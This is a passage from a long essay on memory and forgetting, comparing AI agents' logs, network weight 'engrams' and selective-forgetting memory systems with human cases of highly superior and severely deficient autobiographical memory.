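Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that a thing can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. Michaelian raised a different problem in *Is External Memory Memory?* (2012), arguing that biological memory itself fails most of these tests, since people often can't retrieve what they have stored, and they check what comes to mind before believing it. He also thought that notebooks do a different job from biological memory, which helps people imagine as well as record.

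Clark and Chalmers may be right about Otto, but his case involves semantic memory, which is memory for facts. He might have an address in his notebook without remembering the day he wrote it down. Similarly, if the elder sister's phone counts as part of her mind, she may have known all along what she wrote in the quarrel, but it would take a further argument to show that she remembers writing it.

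Agents don't fit Otto's description very well either. The software may write the log automatically, whether or not the model accepted anything in it, and a search can miss the relevant entry. More importantly, Otto would still exist without his notebook, because he has a body, habits and some memories of his own. A stateless model has nothing comparable, so it is hard to say what continuing individual the store would be added to.

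One way to test whether reading a log is remembering or relearning is to give the log to a different model that took no part in the session. If the new model is equally capable, it should answer questions about the session just as well. That favours calling log-reading relearning, because the first model gains nothing from having been there, just as a stranger could learn as much from Gray as Kent does. But someone who thinks the store is part of the agent can say that the test moved one agent's memory into another. The result fits both descriptions, and choosing between them depends on whether the store is part of the agent.

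People who say that an agent remembers because its log is part of it should also say that replacing the log changes the agent itself. Those who think the agent is the model alone should say that it learns about its past afresh each time it reads the log. This isn't strictly relearning in Álvarez's sense, which requires that the person forget being told and then seem to remember. A model that can see it is reading a log is more like a woman who reads in her old diary that she was furious but doesn't seem to remember it. To put the model in Kent's position, the software would have to add the record to the model's input without indicating its source.

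### A memory trace inside a network

The weights don't raise this problem about boundaries, because nobody doubts that they are part of the model. They raise the problem of distributed traces instead, since the same weights take part in almost everything the model does. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, propose a way to separate out the part that holds a particular piece of learning. "Engram" is the neuroscientists' word for a memory trace, and Kwon and colleagues adopt four tests that neuroscientists use to identify one. For the concept "cat", the tests are:

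- *Specificity*: the engram does nothing when the network sees other things.
- *Reactivation*: it reproduces the network's internal responses to cats.
- *Sufficiency*: adding it to an untrained network gives that network the ability to recognise cats.
- *Necessity*: taking it out removes the ability and leaves the rest alone.

Kwon and colleagues turn these requirements into a formula for each layer of the network:

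W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

W is the layer's weights and W⁺ is the part attributed to cats. Σ⁺ summarises the signals that reach the layer when the network is shown cats, and Σ⁻ does the same for everything else. † marks a kind of division for matrices. In the simplest case, if cats account for nine-tenths of the signal along some direction, the formula assigns nine-tenths of the weights' effect in that direction to the cat engram. To remove the concept, the researchers subtract W⁺, or some multiple of it, from the weights.

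Kwon and colleagues subtracted one class's engram from a network trained to sort pictures into ten classes. The network lost the ability to recognise that class but largely kept its ability to recognise the other nine. They also worked with networks that recognise up to 1,000 classes. In a network that reconstructs pictures of faces, they could add or remove glasses and goatees.

They then tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, after training it on a benchmark about invented authors. On their scale for word-for-word memorisation, the trained model scores 1 and a model that never saw the material scores 0. Their method lowered the score to 0.028, while the best of eight slower methods reached 0.095. Their method also kept about 93% of the model's general usefulness. On a privacy measure, where 1 means that an attacker can't tell the edited model from one that never saw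 the material, it scored only 0.645, against 0.955 for the best alternative. So some trace of the training seems to remain after the engram is removed.

On a causal theory, remembering requires a trace that came from the original event and is at work when the system remembers. These results are evidence that such a trace is at work, since removing the engram also removes the ability. They don't show that it came from the event, because the formula uses only the finished weights and the network's responses to examples. It would give the same engrams for a network that had reached the same weights by a different route. Kwon and colleagues say that they identify a working part of the trained network and don't reconstruct what each concept contributed during learning. When they put the actual change in weights from the later training into the formula, the overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446.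 They explain that changing one layer alters what the next one receives, and that correcting for this throughout the model would take too much computation.

The engrams are also too general to be traces of single events. The cat engram draws on thousands of pictures, and the language-model engram covers facts about a whole group of invented authors. To satisfy Martin and Deutscher, a researcher would have to follow the change made by a single training example and show that it was still helping to produce the output. *AI Engram* therefore gives more support to something like distributed semantic memory. Even as an editing method, it needs further tests. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) points out that the evidence for it comes from single and paired edits, which can't reveal damage that builds up over a long series.

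### The case for "event memory"

Because the meaning of "remembering" is disputed, it helps to have a neutral term for what agents store. "Event memory" is such a term, which is another reason to prefer it to "episodic memory", beyond those Boyle and Blomkvist give. The stored record may lack a narrative and any grasp that the event is past, as well as reliving and awareness of authorship.

Boyle and Blomkvist allow that machine memory can be more than a plain copy. The SOAR architecture stores and returns its past states unaltered. But in one experiment, the humanoid robot iCub had to build the tallest tower it could from blocks of various shapes. It had encountered each shape with only one other before, so it had to combine several past episodes into a plan that matched none of them. Another system stores compressed pictures and fills in the missing parts when it retrieves them. These two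 systems are closer than a verbatim log to the constructive process that Michaelian describes. Boyle and Blomkvist still resist calling this episodic memory, because the methods differ from those of human memory. The picture system fills gaps by continuing a sequence of numbers from left to right, whereas people probably weigh what they have stored against what they expect.

The term "event memory" covers the log of a session, and perhaps a good summary of it, but not a passage that a model reproduces from its weights. An invented entry records no event, so it is not an event memory, though it may look exactly like one.

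The lack of awareness of having done the action matters most for Locke's test. An agent that finds "the assistant deleted the file" in its log, and knows that it is the assistant, can conclude that it deleted the file. Its knowledge is semantic, like that of the man who knows from his parents that he visited the CN Tower. An agent with a complete log may know in this way everything it has done and still have none of the consciousness that Locke thought made a past action one's own.

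## Whether discarding detail improves thinking

Boyle gives two arguments for building artificial agents that forget. One is social, since a system that kept everything it learned about people could harm them. The other, which comes from Michaelian, is about searching. As Boyle explains in extracts published as *Machines with perfect memory would be dangerous* (2022), a memory has to retrieve records as well as store them, and retrieval gets harder as the store fills with records nobody will need. A good memory therefore keeps what matters and tends to forget the rest.

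This argument claims both that a good memory gives priority to what is likely to be useful and that it should lose everything else. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as a librarian can put the popular books by the door and still keep the rest. The evidence for the first claim is also much better than the evidence for the second.

### Which memories are likely to be needed

Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), asked what a memory should do if it holds far more than it can offer at once. Their method, rational analysis, starts by working out the best solution to a problem that the world sets, and then checks whether people's minds behave as that solution would. Let p be the probability that a person needs a given memory now, G the gain from retrieving it and C the cost of considering it. The best policy is to consider memories in order, starting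 with the highest p, and to stop when

C > pG

If finding the right name is worth 100 times the effort of considering one candidate, the search should stop once each remaining candidate has less than a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

Anderson and Schooler could not record every demand on people's memories, so they used three written records instead. The first was two years of *New York Times* headlines, in which readers must remember what each word refers to. The second was parents' speech to children, and the third was the senders of Anderson's email from 1985 to 1989. They examined stretches of 100 days, or 100 utterances, to find what predicted that an item would appear in the 101st.

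Past frequency predicted well whether a word or an email sender would appear again. A word that had been in the headlines on 20 of the past 100 days had about a 20% chance of appearing the next day. The chance was about three-quarters of the past proportion for words in parents' speech and about nine-tenths for email senders, because new words and new senders kept arriving.

Recency mattered too. Anderson and Schooler found that the odds of a word appearing in the headlines, p/(1 − p), fell in proportion to T^−0.73, where T is the number of days since the word last appeared. Each doubling of T therefore cuts the odds by about 40%, whether from one day to two or from thirty to sixty. The exponents for speech and email were similar, at −0.77 and −0.83. An exponential decline, which would cut the odds by the same fraction every day, did not fit the data.

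Human forgetting follows the same kind of curve. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler found that his savings fell roughly in proportion to T^−0.126, where T is the delay, and that an exponential curve fitted his results badly.

They also found a more surprising memory effect in the headlines. People who study a word twice do better on a test soon afterwards if the two sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. Similarly, among words that had appeared exactly twice, those with close appearances were more likely to reappear soon, while those with widely spaced appearances were more likely to reappear after a long gap. A word that appeared twice in one week and then not for a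 month probably belonged to a news story that had ended.

These matches are probably not all coincidences, though Anderson and Schooler admit that they could be. Their theory predicts the shape of the curve but not its steepness, and Ebbinghaus forgot far more slowly than words left the headlines. The records also measure only p, but the formula depends on G as well. For example, the elder sister may have gone twelve years without thinking about where her mother kept the will, but remembering it will matter a great deal on the day she needs to know.

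Anderson and Schooler's theory concerns how available a memory is. Its formula includes a cost of considering a memory, C, but no cost of keeping one, so a mind that stored everything and ranked it well would satisfy the theory.

### When recalling one thing hides another

Recalling some memories also seems to make others less available. In 1994 the psychologists Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork had people study words from eight categories, in pairs such as "fruit: orange" and "fruit: banana". The participants then practised recalling half of the words from half of the categories, with hints such as "fruit: or__". About 20 minutes later they tried to recall all the words.

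Participants recalled about 74% of the words they had practised, about 49% of the words from categories they hadn't practised, and only about 38% of the unpractised words from practised categories. Practising "orange", for example, made "banana" harder to recall than if they had practised no fruit words. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting.

Many later experiments have found the effect, but psychologists disagree about its cause. Michael Anderson thinks the mind suppresses "banana" because it competes with "orange". Others think "orange" just comes to mind first and blocks "banana". Kou Murayama and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 2014 and found that the results mostly favoured suppression, though some were hard to reconcile with it.

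It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Malcolm MacLeod and Neil Macrae reported in 2001 that it disappeared when they tested people a day after the practice, but some later studies found it after longer delays. Where it disappears, the words must have been inaccessible rather than erased.

Being less able to recall fruits does not obviously improve thinking. The best sign of a benefit comes from a 2007 brain-scanning study by Brice Kuhl and colleagues, in which people who forgot more of the competing words showed a larger drop in the activity of control regions as they kept practising. Forgetting those words may have made the task easier. This is only a correlation, but it fits William James's view that a person needs to keep most memories out of mind at any given moment.

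### Overfitting and a changing world

Another argument for forgetting would apply even if searching memory took no time or effort. In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, Richards and Frankland (2017) argue that the purpose of memory is to help animals make good decisions, and that some accurate information makes those decisions worse. They doubt that people forget in order to make room, because by one estimate they give, a tenth of the brain's neurons could store about a billion separate memories.

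Richards and Frankland think that forgetting prevents overfitting, which happens when a model fits the random details of its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. If somebody plots the prices of ten houses against their floor areas, a curve that passes through all ten points may give an absurd price for an eleventh house, while a straight line that misses each point slightly may do well. In their example, they think somebody who remembers only that footballs are usually made of pentagons and hexagons is better prepared for the next football than if she remembered the exact markings on every one she has seen.

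Engineers often limit overfitting in neural networks with a method called weight decay. They train the network to minimise

E + λ Σw²

where E is its error on the training examples, the w's are its weights and λ sets how heavily large weights count against it. A weight shrinks towards zero unless the examples keep justifying it. Richards and Frankland compare this to the weakening of connections between neurons, which is one way that brains forget.

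The comparison between forgetting and weight decay only partly supports the claim that discarding detail improves thinking. Weight decay simplifies the network, but engineers keep the training examples and usually train the network on them many times. Deleting examples would normally make overfitting worse, because it is easier to fit a curve to five data points than to ten. A learner can therefore keep both a simple rule for making predictions and a complete record.

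Brains may not be able to separate generalising from forgetting so neatly. Richards and Frankland describe rats that were shocked in one box and at first feared only that box, but later feared a different one too. When researchers blocked one of the brain's mechanisms of forgetting, the fear did not spread. Generalising and forgetting may therefore share a mechanism in rats. But the rats that feared a harmless box may not have learned anything, and may just have forgotten which box was dangerous.

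The experiments on flexibility are more convincing. Researchers taught flies that one smell came with a shock and another didn't, and then swapped the smells. Slowing the flies' forgetting made them worse at learning the new arrangement, and speeding it up made them better. In another experiment, mice learned where a platform was in a pool of water. Some then grew extra neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and these neurons made them forget the location. When the researchers moved the platform to the opposite side, these mice found it more efficiently than the others. A related test with smells showed that the extra neurons helped only when the new lesson contradicted the old one, so the neurons had not simply made the mice better learners.

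These animals did better without the old memory because it competed with the new one. A person whose favourite restaurant has moved can remember both addresses and know which is out of date. Richards and Frankland themselves point out that brains can reduce such conflicts by tying memories to the contexts in which they formed. Forgetting is most useful to a learner that has no good way to mark a memory as old.

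That may be true of a neural network's weights, where new learning changes the same numbers that store earlier learning. Liu, who researches how AI systems can keep learning, told Rice Business that a system that tries to preserve everything can lose its ability to adapt. An archive of dated messages doesn't have this problem, because adding a message doesn't change the others.

### Learners that keep every example

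Some learners discard nothing and still generalise. Psychologists developed one as a theory of how people sort things into kinds. In exemplar models, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer introduced in 1978 and Robert Nosofsky extended in the 1980s, a person stores each example she meets and never makes a summary of the category. She sorts a new animal, x, by comparing it with every stored one:

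P(dog | x) = (summed similarity of x to the stored dogs) / (summed similarity of x to all stored animals)

Suppose a child has stored three dogs and two cats, and the similarity between two animals starts at 1 and halves with each feature on which they differ. A new animal differs from one dog in one feature and from the other two dogs in two features each, so its total similarity to the dogs is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. It differs from each cat in three features, so its total similarity to the cats is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. The probability that she calls it a dog is 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%.

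She makes this judgement without losing any differences between the animals. The differences affect the sum by making some animals less similar than others. Funes could store the dog of 3:14 and the dog of 3:15 as separate examples and use both to recognise a third.

The model also explains why people who have seen distorted versions of a pattern of dots readily classify the undistorted original, which they have never seen. The original resembles all of the distortions, so a person who remembered every one of them would find it easy to classify. People might instead have averaged the distortions and discarded them, but the result doesn't require this.

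Researchers still dispute whether people sort things this way. Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire found in 1993 that patients with amnesia sorted dot patterns about as well as other people, but were much worse at recognising which patterns they had seen. This suggested that knowledge of a category doesn't depend on memory for examples. Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in 1998 that blurred memories of the examples could be good enough for sorting but too poor for recognition. Even if the model is wrong about people, it shows that a thinker could keep every example and still have general ideas.

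A simpler learner of this kind comes with a mathematical guarantee. The nearest-neighbour rule stores every example and gives each new case the label of the most similar one. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with two categories and an ever-growing number of examples, its error rate R settles within these limits:

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

R* is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve. If R* is 5%, the nearest-neighbour rule will be wrong at most 9.5% of the time, given enough examples. The nearest example is then practically identical to the new case. If 5% of such cases have the rarer label, the rule fails when only the new case or only its neighbour has that label, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Letting more neighbours vote as the store grows can bring the error down to R*.

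Deleting examples can help the single-neighbour rule. In 1972 Dennis Wilson proposed removing every stored example whose label differs from that of most of its neighbours, so that unusual cases no longer cause errors. But using the most common label among several neighbours gives much the same protection without deleting the unusual cases.

These learners have to select in another way, through their measure of similarity. If it gives the weather as much importance as the shape of the ears, they will sort animals badly. The guarantee holds only as the number of examples approaches infinity, and a learner may need an enormous number to get near it when each example has many features. Comparing a new case with every stored example takes time, so Anderson and Schooler's C applies here too.

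Discarding rare details can make a learner less accurate. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman considered data in which a few categories are common and many are rare. Suppose a collection of 50,000 labelled bird photographs includes 5,000 species that appear only once. If each of these species makes up one in 50,000 future photographs, together they will make up 10%. A learner that dismissed each single example as a fluke would have to guess the species in all of those future photographs.

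Feldman proved that, with data like these, a learner that fails to fit its single examples is less accurate than it could be, and the more of them it fails to fit, the larger the shortfall. Some single examples will be mislabelled, such as a sparrow labelled "eagle", but the learner cannot distinguish these from the correct ones, so it does best to memorise them all. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that memorised pictures do help image classifiers recognise similar new ones.

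Feldman's result counters part of the argument from overfitting. A detail that happened once may be noise, or it may be the only example of something that will matter again, like the elder sister's one bad reaction to penicillin. Richards and Frankland are right that accidents in the data can mislead a learner, but a learner that discarded everything unusual would also lose the record of that reaction.

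### Selective forgetting in AI agents

In 2026, several research groups published tests of selective forgetting, the rules for dropping or down-ranking records in an AI agent's memory store. These tests check Boyle's proposal more directly. To show that deletion itself helps, an experiment would have to compare two otherwise identical agents, one that deletes records and one that keeps them all.

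Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, describe a system that gives each record a strength, v, which falls with its age in days, t:

v(t) = v(0) · exp(−λt^β)

The rate λ is lower for more important records. The software calculates importance from how relevant a record is to recent conversation, how often the agent uses it and how new it is. The exponent β is 0.8 for records in a long-term layer and 1.2 for those in a short-term layer. A record with no importance loses half its strength in about 11 days in the long-term layer and about 5 days in the short-term layer. Each use strengthens a record, and the software deletes records that become too weak or go unused for too long. A language model merges related records and settles conflicts between them, and the software weakens the older of two contradictory records.

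Wei and colleagues say that this imitates Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, which they take to be exponential. Anderson and Schooler showed that Ebbinghaus's results don't fit an exponential. In the short-term layer, the fraction lost each day increases as a record ages, whereas Ebbinghaus lost a smaller fraction as time went on. The rule could still be useful, but its resemblance to human memory is not a reason to expect that.

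FadeMem's developers tested it on two existing collections of long conversations and on 30-day exchanges that they simulated. In the simulation, FadeMem retained 82.1% of the critical facts using 55% of the storage, while Mem0, a rival system that used all of the storage, retained 78.4%. On questions that required combining several records, FadeMem scored 29.4 out of 100 and Mem0 scored 28.4.

The saving in storage is clear, but the slightly better answers may have nothing to do with deletion. Wei and colleagues also tested FadeMem with its separate layers, conflict resolution and merging removed in turn, but they report no run with only decay and deletion switched off. Merging made the largest difference. Without it, the score on the same questions fell to 13.6, less than half of Mem0's, even though the system still deleted faded records.

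In *Selective Forgetting*, Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026) give the clearest measurement of deletion's effects. Their system turns conversations into a graph of linked items, such as people, places and preferences. It scores each item by its age, its number of links, and how recently and how often the agent has used it, then removes the lowest-scoring items. Rusu and colleagues built one graph of 27,021 items from the conversations behind 500 test questions, and compared the agent's answers before and after a single round of removal.

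The removal took out 9.8% of the items in the graph. The answers' overlap with the correct wording barely changed. The share that a language model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, which could be due to chance. So the removal did little or no harm, but it didn't improve the answers either. The researchers didn't test removing a random tenth for comparison, so choosing items with the scoring rule may have been no better than choosing them at random.

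In the same study, the agent got 45.4% of the answers right when each question had its own small graph, compared with 30.0% when all the conversations shared one graph. This supports Boyle's premise that irrelevant records get in the way. However, an agent that searched the original text instead of a graph got 53.6% right. The gap was widest on questions about something the assistant had said earlier, where the agent got 91.1% right using the original text and 60.7% using the graph. Turning a conversation into a list of items had discarded the wording these questions depended on. Rusu and colleagues caution that they used one small model to build the graphs, and that a better one might lose less.

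*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) reports much larger gains from RD-Forget, a system that deletes nothing and instead makes a new selection from its complete archive for each question. Suppose Mira used to work for Acme and now works for Beryl, which is in Lyon. If somebody asks where she works now, the system hides the record about Acme but keeps the one about Beryl's location, because a change of employer doesn't affect facts about where companies are. If somebody asks about her previous job, the system makes the Acme record available again.

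Li and Li found that RD-Forget gave more accurate answers than two other memory systems on three sets of questions, with all four language models they tried. In further tests with one of those models, leaving outdated facts in view lowered accuracy from 92% to 69% on questions about long conversations, from 94% to 60% on questions about updated facts, and from 74% to 51% on questions that required a chain of revised facts. Selecting memories without knowing the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points.

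An outdated fact can therefore badly harm a model's answers when it reaches the model, and hiding the fact is enough to prevent this. Li and Li did not test permanently deleting the old facts, which might have worked just as well for questions about the present but would have made it impossible to answer a question about Mira's previous job. A drawback of their method is that a language model has to go through the stored history again for every question. In two of the three sets, the same family of models also graded the answers.

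These experiments support Boyle's claim that an agent needs to set most of its records aside, but they give little reason to think it has to delete them. The large gains come from better selection, and deletion mainly saves space. Saving space may be reason enough to delete records on a phone or in a service with millions of users.

Deletion is easier to justify when a record is dangerous. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested selective forgetting on records from a customer-service assistant at China Mobile. It reports removing all of the hazardous content while keeping more than 70% of the valuable content, which could still mean losing almost 30% of what was useful. But a password or malicious instruction left in the archive is safe only as long as the search never returns it and nobody else gets in, so erasing it protects people in a way that better selection of what to retrieve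 cannot.

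## People who remember almost every day, and people who relive none

Experiments with flies, word lists and software can show whether discarding detail helps with a task, but not whether a person has to forget in order to have a self. The closest available test is to study people at the extremes of autobiographical memory. Some can say what they did on most days of their adult lives, while others can't relive a single one. If a stable self-conception depends on forgetting, the first group should have trouble maintaining one, and if it depends on reliving the past, the second group should.

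### Jill Price and the tests for HSAM

Jill Price, an American born in 1965, was 34 when she wrote to researchers in California about her memory. The 2024 review *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, by Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, quotes her describing her memory as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh published the first modern account of such a memory in 2006, calling her AJ.

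In one test, researchers asked Price without warning to write down the date of every Easter since 1980. She took ten minutes and got one date wrong, by two days. She also wrote down what she had done on each date. Price is Jewish, so she had no religious reason to keep track of Easter. When they repeated the test two years later, she got every date right, and what she wrote about her own life matched her earlier answers.

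Price scored near the maximum on a general memory scale, but she had trouble with a card-sorting test in which the rule keeps changing. That trouble fits Richards and Frankland's argument that forgetting keeps animals flexible. But Talbot and colleagues report that later participants performed normally on other tests of mental control, so the difficulty may have been specific to Price.

Researchers have since identified almost a hundred more people with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM), mostly with two quizzes. The first has 30 questions about public events. In half of them, candidates get an event and have to give its date, and in the other half they get a date and have to say what happened. They also have to name the day of the week. People with ordinary memories score close to zero. Candidates who score at least 50% go on to the second quiz, where they get ten random dates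 since they were 15. For each one, they have to name the day of the week, a public event from within a month of the date, and something they did themselves. The pass mark is 65%.

A person can therefore miss a third of the marks on the second quiz and still count as having HSAM. The researchers usually cannot check the personal answers. They trust these answers because people who get the weekdays and news events right, and who give the same personal answers months later, are unlikely to be making them up.

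### How much people with HSAM forget

LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, measured how quickly people with this kind of memory (HSAM) forget. They telephoned 27 people with HSAM and 20 without it, and asked them to describe each day of the past week, then the same seven dates one year and ten years earlier. A month later they called again, without warning, and asked about the original week. Participants had two minutes for each day. Two scorers counted the details specific to that day, so "I took my brother to the dentist in the morning" counted as three details.

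The two groups gave about the same number of details about the past week. When LePort and colleagues asked about that week again a month later, the HSAM group gave about 18 more details per day than the comparison group. The difference was about 17 for days a year earlier and 14 for days ten years earlier, about which the comparison group could recall almost nothing. But the HSAM group also forgot a good deal, giving about 15 fewer details per day after a month than after a week. The comparison group lost roughly twice as many.

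Almost everyone had more to say about the past week than the two-minute limit allowed, so the limit may have hidden a difference between the groups. It probably also made the loss over the following month look smaller than it was. LePort and colleagues retested five people from each group with no limit and found no significant difference, but with so few people they could have detected only a large one.

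LePort and colleagues conclude that people with HSAM take in about as much as anyone else but keep it far longer. The HSAM group still forgot, only more slowly, so these results don't support the suggestion in Talbot and colleagues' review that such people are "unable to forget" personal experiences.

BB, a young British man with HSAM, also has gaps in his memory. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* that he gave detailed memories for 88.4% of 500 dates, leaving 58 for which he gave none. Researchers later retested him on 50 dates for which he had reported a memory three months earlier and 50 for which he had not. This time he reported a memory for 43 of the first set and 15 of the second. If the 15 new memories were genuine, they had been inaccessible three months before, like the words that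 Tulving and Pearlstone's pupils recalled only when they saw the category names.

HSAM also doesn't protect people from false memories. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues gave three standard tests to 20 people with HSAM and 38 without it. In the first, participants studied lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and many later remembered a related word, such as "sleep", that hadn't been on the list. In the second, the researchers asked about news footage of United Airlines Flight 93 crashing in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001, though no such footage exists. In the third, participants looked at photographs of an event and then read an account of it that contained errors. People with HSAM were as likely as the others to have false memories on the first two tests, and had slightly more on the third.

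People with HSAM are also no better than others at remembering how they felt. Linda Levine and colleagues found that they recalled their emotions after an election no more accurately than a comparison group did, whether three weeks or six months later. If the elder sister from the quarrel over the house had HSAM, she might remember every word her sister wrote and still be wrong about how much it had hurt.

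Their memory is also strongest for things that concern themselves. In another study by LePort's group, an experimenter asked participants about their own lives and told them stories in return, such as one about seeing a gun on campus. People with HSAM later remembered their own answers unusually well but remembered the experimenter's stories no better than anyone else did.

Remembering far more than usual doesn't seem to damage most of these people's thinking. In Talbot and colleagues' review, people with HSAM generally had normal intelligence, and their creative and critical thinking was about as good as other people's. They tolerated ambiguity less well, but nothing in the review suggests that they had trouble with general ideas, as Borges's narrator thought Funes did. None of them has perfect recall, though, so we can't learn from them what would happen to someone who forgot nothing.

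### Keeping memories out of mind

William James's argument for forgetting requires only that most memories stay out of mind for the moment. People with HSAM have far more memories to keep out, so they might be unusually good or unusually bad at it.

*Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory* (Santangelo, Pedale and colleagues, 2025) tested directed forgetting in 12 Italians with HSAM and 30 other people. Participants lay in a brain scanner and saw 54 words, one at a time, each followed a few seconds later by a letter that meant "remember" or "forget". About five minutes after the last word, they saw all 54 again, mixed with 54 new ones, and had to say which were old.

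Across both groups, participants recognised 75% of the words they had been told to remember and 64% of those they had been told to forget. The instruction to forget lowered recognition by 10 percentage points in the HSAM group and by 12 in the other group, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

The HSAM group's brain activity did differ. They had more activity in several frontal and parietal regions as soon as a word appeared, before they knew whether to keep it. They also had more activity along the midline of the brain after being told to forget a word that they later forgot. Santangelo and colleagues suggest that people with HSAM process what they see more fully than other people and then have to work harder to forget it. This is possible, but the same regions are active in several kinds of mental work, and the researchers acknowledge that the early activity could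 come from storing the word, recalling old memories it called up, or holding it in mind.

The experiment also doesn't directly address the question that matters for James's argument. Forgetting the word "table" after five minutes is much easier than forgetting a humiliating birthday, and people with HSAM have ordinary memories for word lists. Santangelo and colleagues chose words for that reason, so that both groups would start with similar recall, and they recommend testing autobiographical memories next.

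Talbot, Gatti and colleagues tested whether DT, a 33-year-old Italian journalist who had scored over 90% on both HSAM quizzes, was unusually good at suppression. His six tests required him to hold back a response or ignore a distraction, such as by naming the colour of the ink in which another colour's name is printed. He did about as well as 20 men of his age and education. DT says he has control over what he recalls, so he must have some other way of keeping the rest of his past out of mind. Talbot and colleagues suggest that having so many memories may itself help. If someone connects thunderstorms with only one event, a storm will probably bring it to mind, but if they connect them with forty, perhaps none will come.

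That idea is untested. Talbot and colleagues say that no study has yet examined involuntary memories in people with HSAM, even though Price complained of such memories and they kept Funes awake.

### Distress and obsession

People with HSAM differ widely in how they feel about it and in their mental health. Price found her memory exhausting, and she also had phobias and a history of depression and took medication for anxiety. RS, an Australian woman, has diagnoses of autism, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. But DT has no psychiatric diagnosis and has a successful career. GC, an Italian man whom researchers tested at 75 and again at 80, had no clinical symptoms either, and his score on the public events quiz rose between the two tests.

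A French girl known as TL seems to have found a way to manage her memories. According to the Paris Brain Institute's *Mental Time Travel* (2025), the 17-year-old imagines a low-ceilinged "white room" where her memories are filed in binders by theme and date. She keeps her grandfather's death in a chest there, and goes to a separate room of pack ice when she needs to calm down. Nautilus reports that recalling her past mostly doesn't upset her. Her case is less certain than the others because, as Dolan (2025) points out in *Teenager with hyperthymesia exhibits extraordinary mental time travel abilities*, the researchers didn't use the usual HSAM quizzes, and TL herself said that some of what she remembers may come from dreams.

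Obsessional traits are common in HSAM. LePort and colleagues gave a questionnaire about these traits to 32 people with HSAM, who scored 31.8 on average, compared with 23.2 for the study's comparison group and 33.3 for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder in an earlier study. Among the 19 who also described the same week twice, a month apart, those with higher obsessional scores gave more consistent accounts. Some participants say that when they are stuck in traffic or trying to fall asleep, they go over what they did on that date in earlier years. This habit would strengthen their memories, as revision does for students.

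Rehearsal can't be the whole explanation. In *Brain activation in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, Mazzoni, Clark and De Bartolo (2019) report that BB showed no sign of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and neither do DT and GC. A study of eight people with HSAM also found no connection between their obsessional scores and the speed or detail of their recall. Having so many memories might also make some people more likely to go over them, so it is hard to say which comes first.

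*Highly superior autobiographical memory in early adolescence* (Pedale, Puccio and colleagues, 2026) describes the youngest case so far, a 13-year-old boy, AA, whose mother had contacted the researchers. They built a quiz for him from school records, holiday photographs and public events connected with his interests, so they could check his answers better than researchers could in most studies of adults. *Scientists had never seen this extremely rare memory condition in a child* (Dolan, 2026) reports that AA scored 96.3%, while his younger sister and six other children averaged 19.6%. He lost marks only on the holiday photographs.

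AA scored above the clinical threshold for obsessive-compulsive tendencies, so he already had both these tendencies and his unusual memory at 13. In questionnaires, he and his parents reported no problems with anxiety, depression or social life. This suggests that children may not need to forget most of their days to develop normally, but AA is only one boy, and nobody knows how he will feel about his memory at 40.

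These cases also can't show how common distress is among people with HSAM. Nearly all the people studied, or their families, came forward, and people who want help, as Price did, may be more likely to write to a neuroscientist than people who have never thought of their memory as a problem. Publicity may also attract people who are proud of their memory. The samples overlap too, with one group of eight people appearing in three of the 20 studies that Talbot and colleagues reviewed. None of those studies was designed to measure how clear or stable the participants' self-conceptions were. The evidence shows that some people remember most of their days and live well, but it reveals little about how this affects their view of who they are.

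### Living without reliving the past

People with severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) are at the other extreme. In 2015 Daniela Palombo, Brian Levine and colleagues described three healthy adults who said they had never been able to relive events from their own lives. They managed well in daily life, and they could learn and remember normally as long as a task didn't require recollecting a particular occasion. Brain recordings lacked some of the usual signs of recollection, which supported their accounts.

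One of them, Susie McKinnon, later told her story to the magazine *Wired*. She knows she has been on holidays with her husband and where they went, but she can't relive any of them. She still has definite views about her temperament and beliefs.

*Lifelong impairment in episodic re-experiencing* (Conti, Teghil and colleagues, 2023) describes another case, DR, a 53-year-old Italian woman. She can't recall particular events from a holiday, even when people who were with her give her hints. To find a memory, she starts from a period of her life and narrows down, or moves from one fact about herself to another. She can learn dance steps, has a master's degree, and lives and works independently. She describes her relationships as satisfying and says her memory has not held her back, although it frustrates her when, for example, a friend is astonished that she has forgotten a trip they took together.

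DR's difficulties go somewhat beyond her own past. She scored below the normal range on questions about famous events from two of the three periods tested, and she knew unusually little about famous people. Conti and colleagues compared her accounts of her own life with those of only seven other women. Some people with SDAM also have little or no visual imagery. The British physicist Nicholas Watkins, who has written about his own SDAM, can't picture anything. When such people say that they don't relive events, they may partly mean that they can't picture them.

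Even so, SDAM is good evidence that people can have a self-conception without reliving their past. DR knows what she has studied, where she works and which people matter to her. Conti and colleagues cite the common view that autobiographical memory keeps the self continuous over time. If that is right, the semantic part of that memory seems to be enough for DR.

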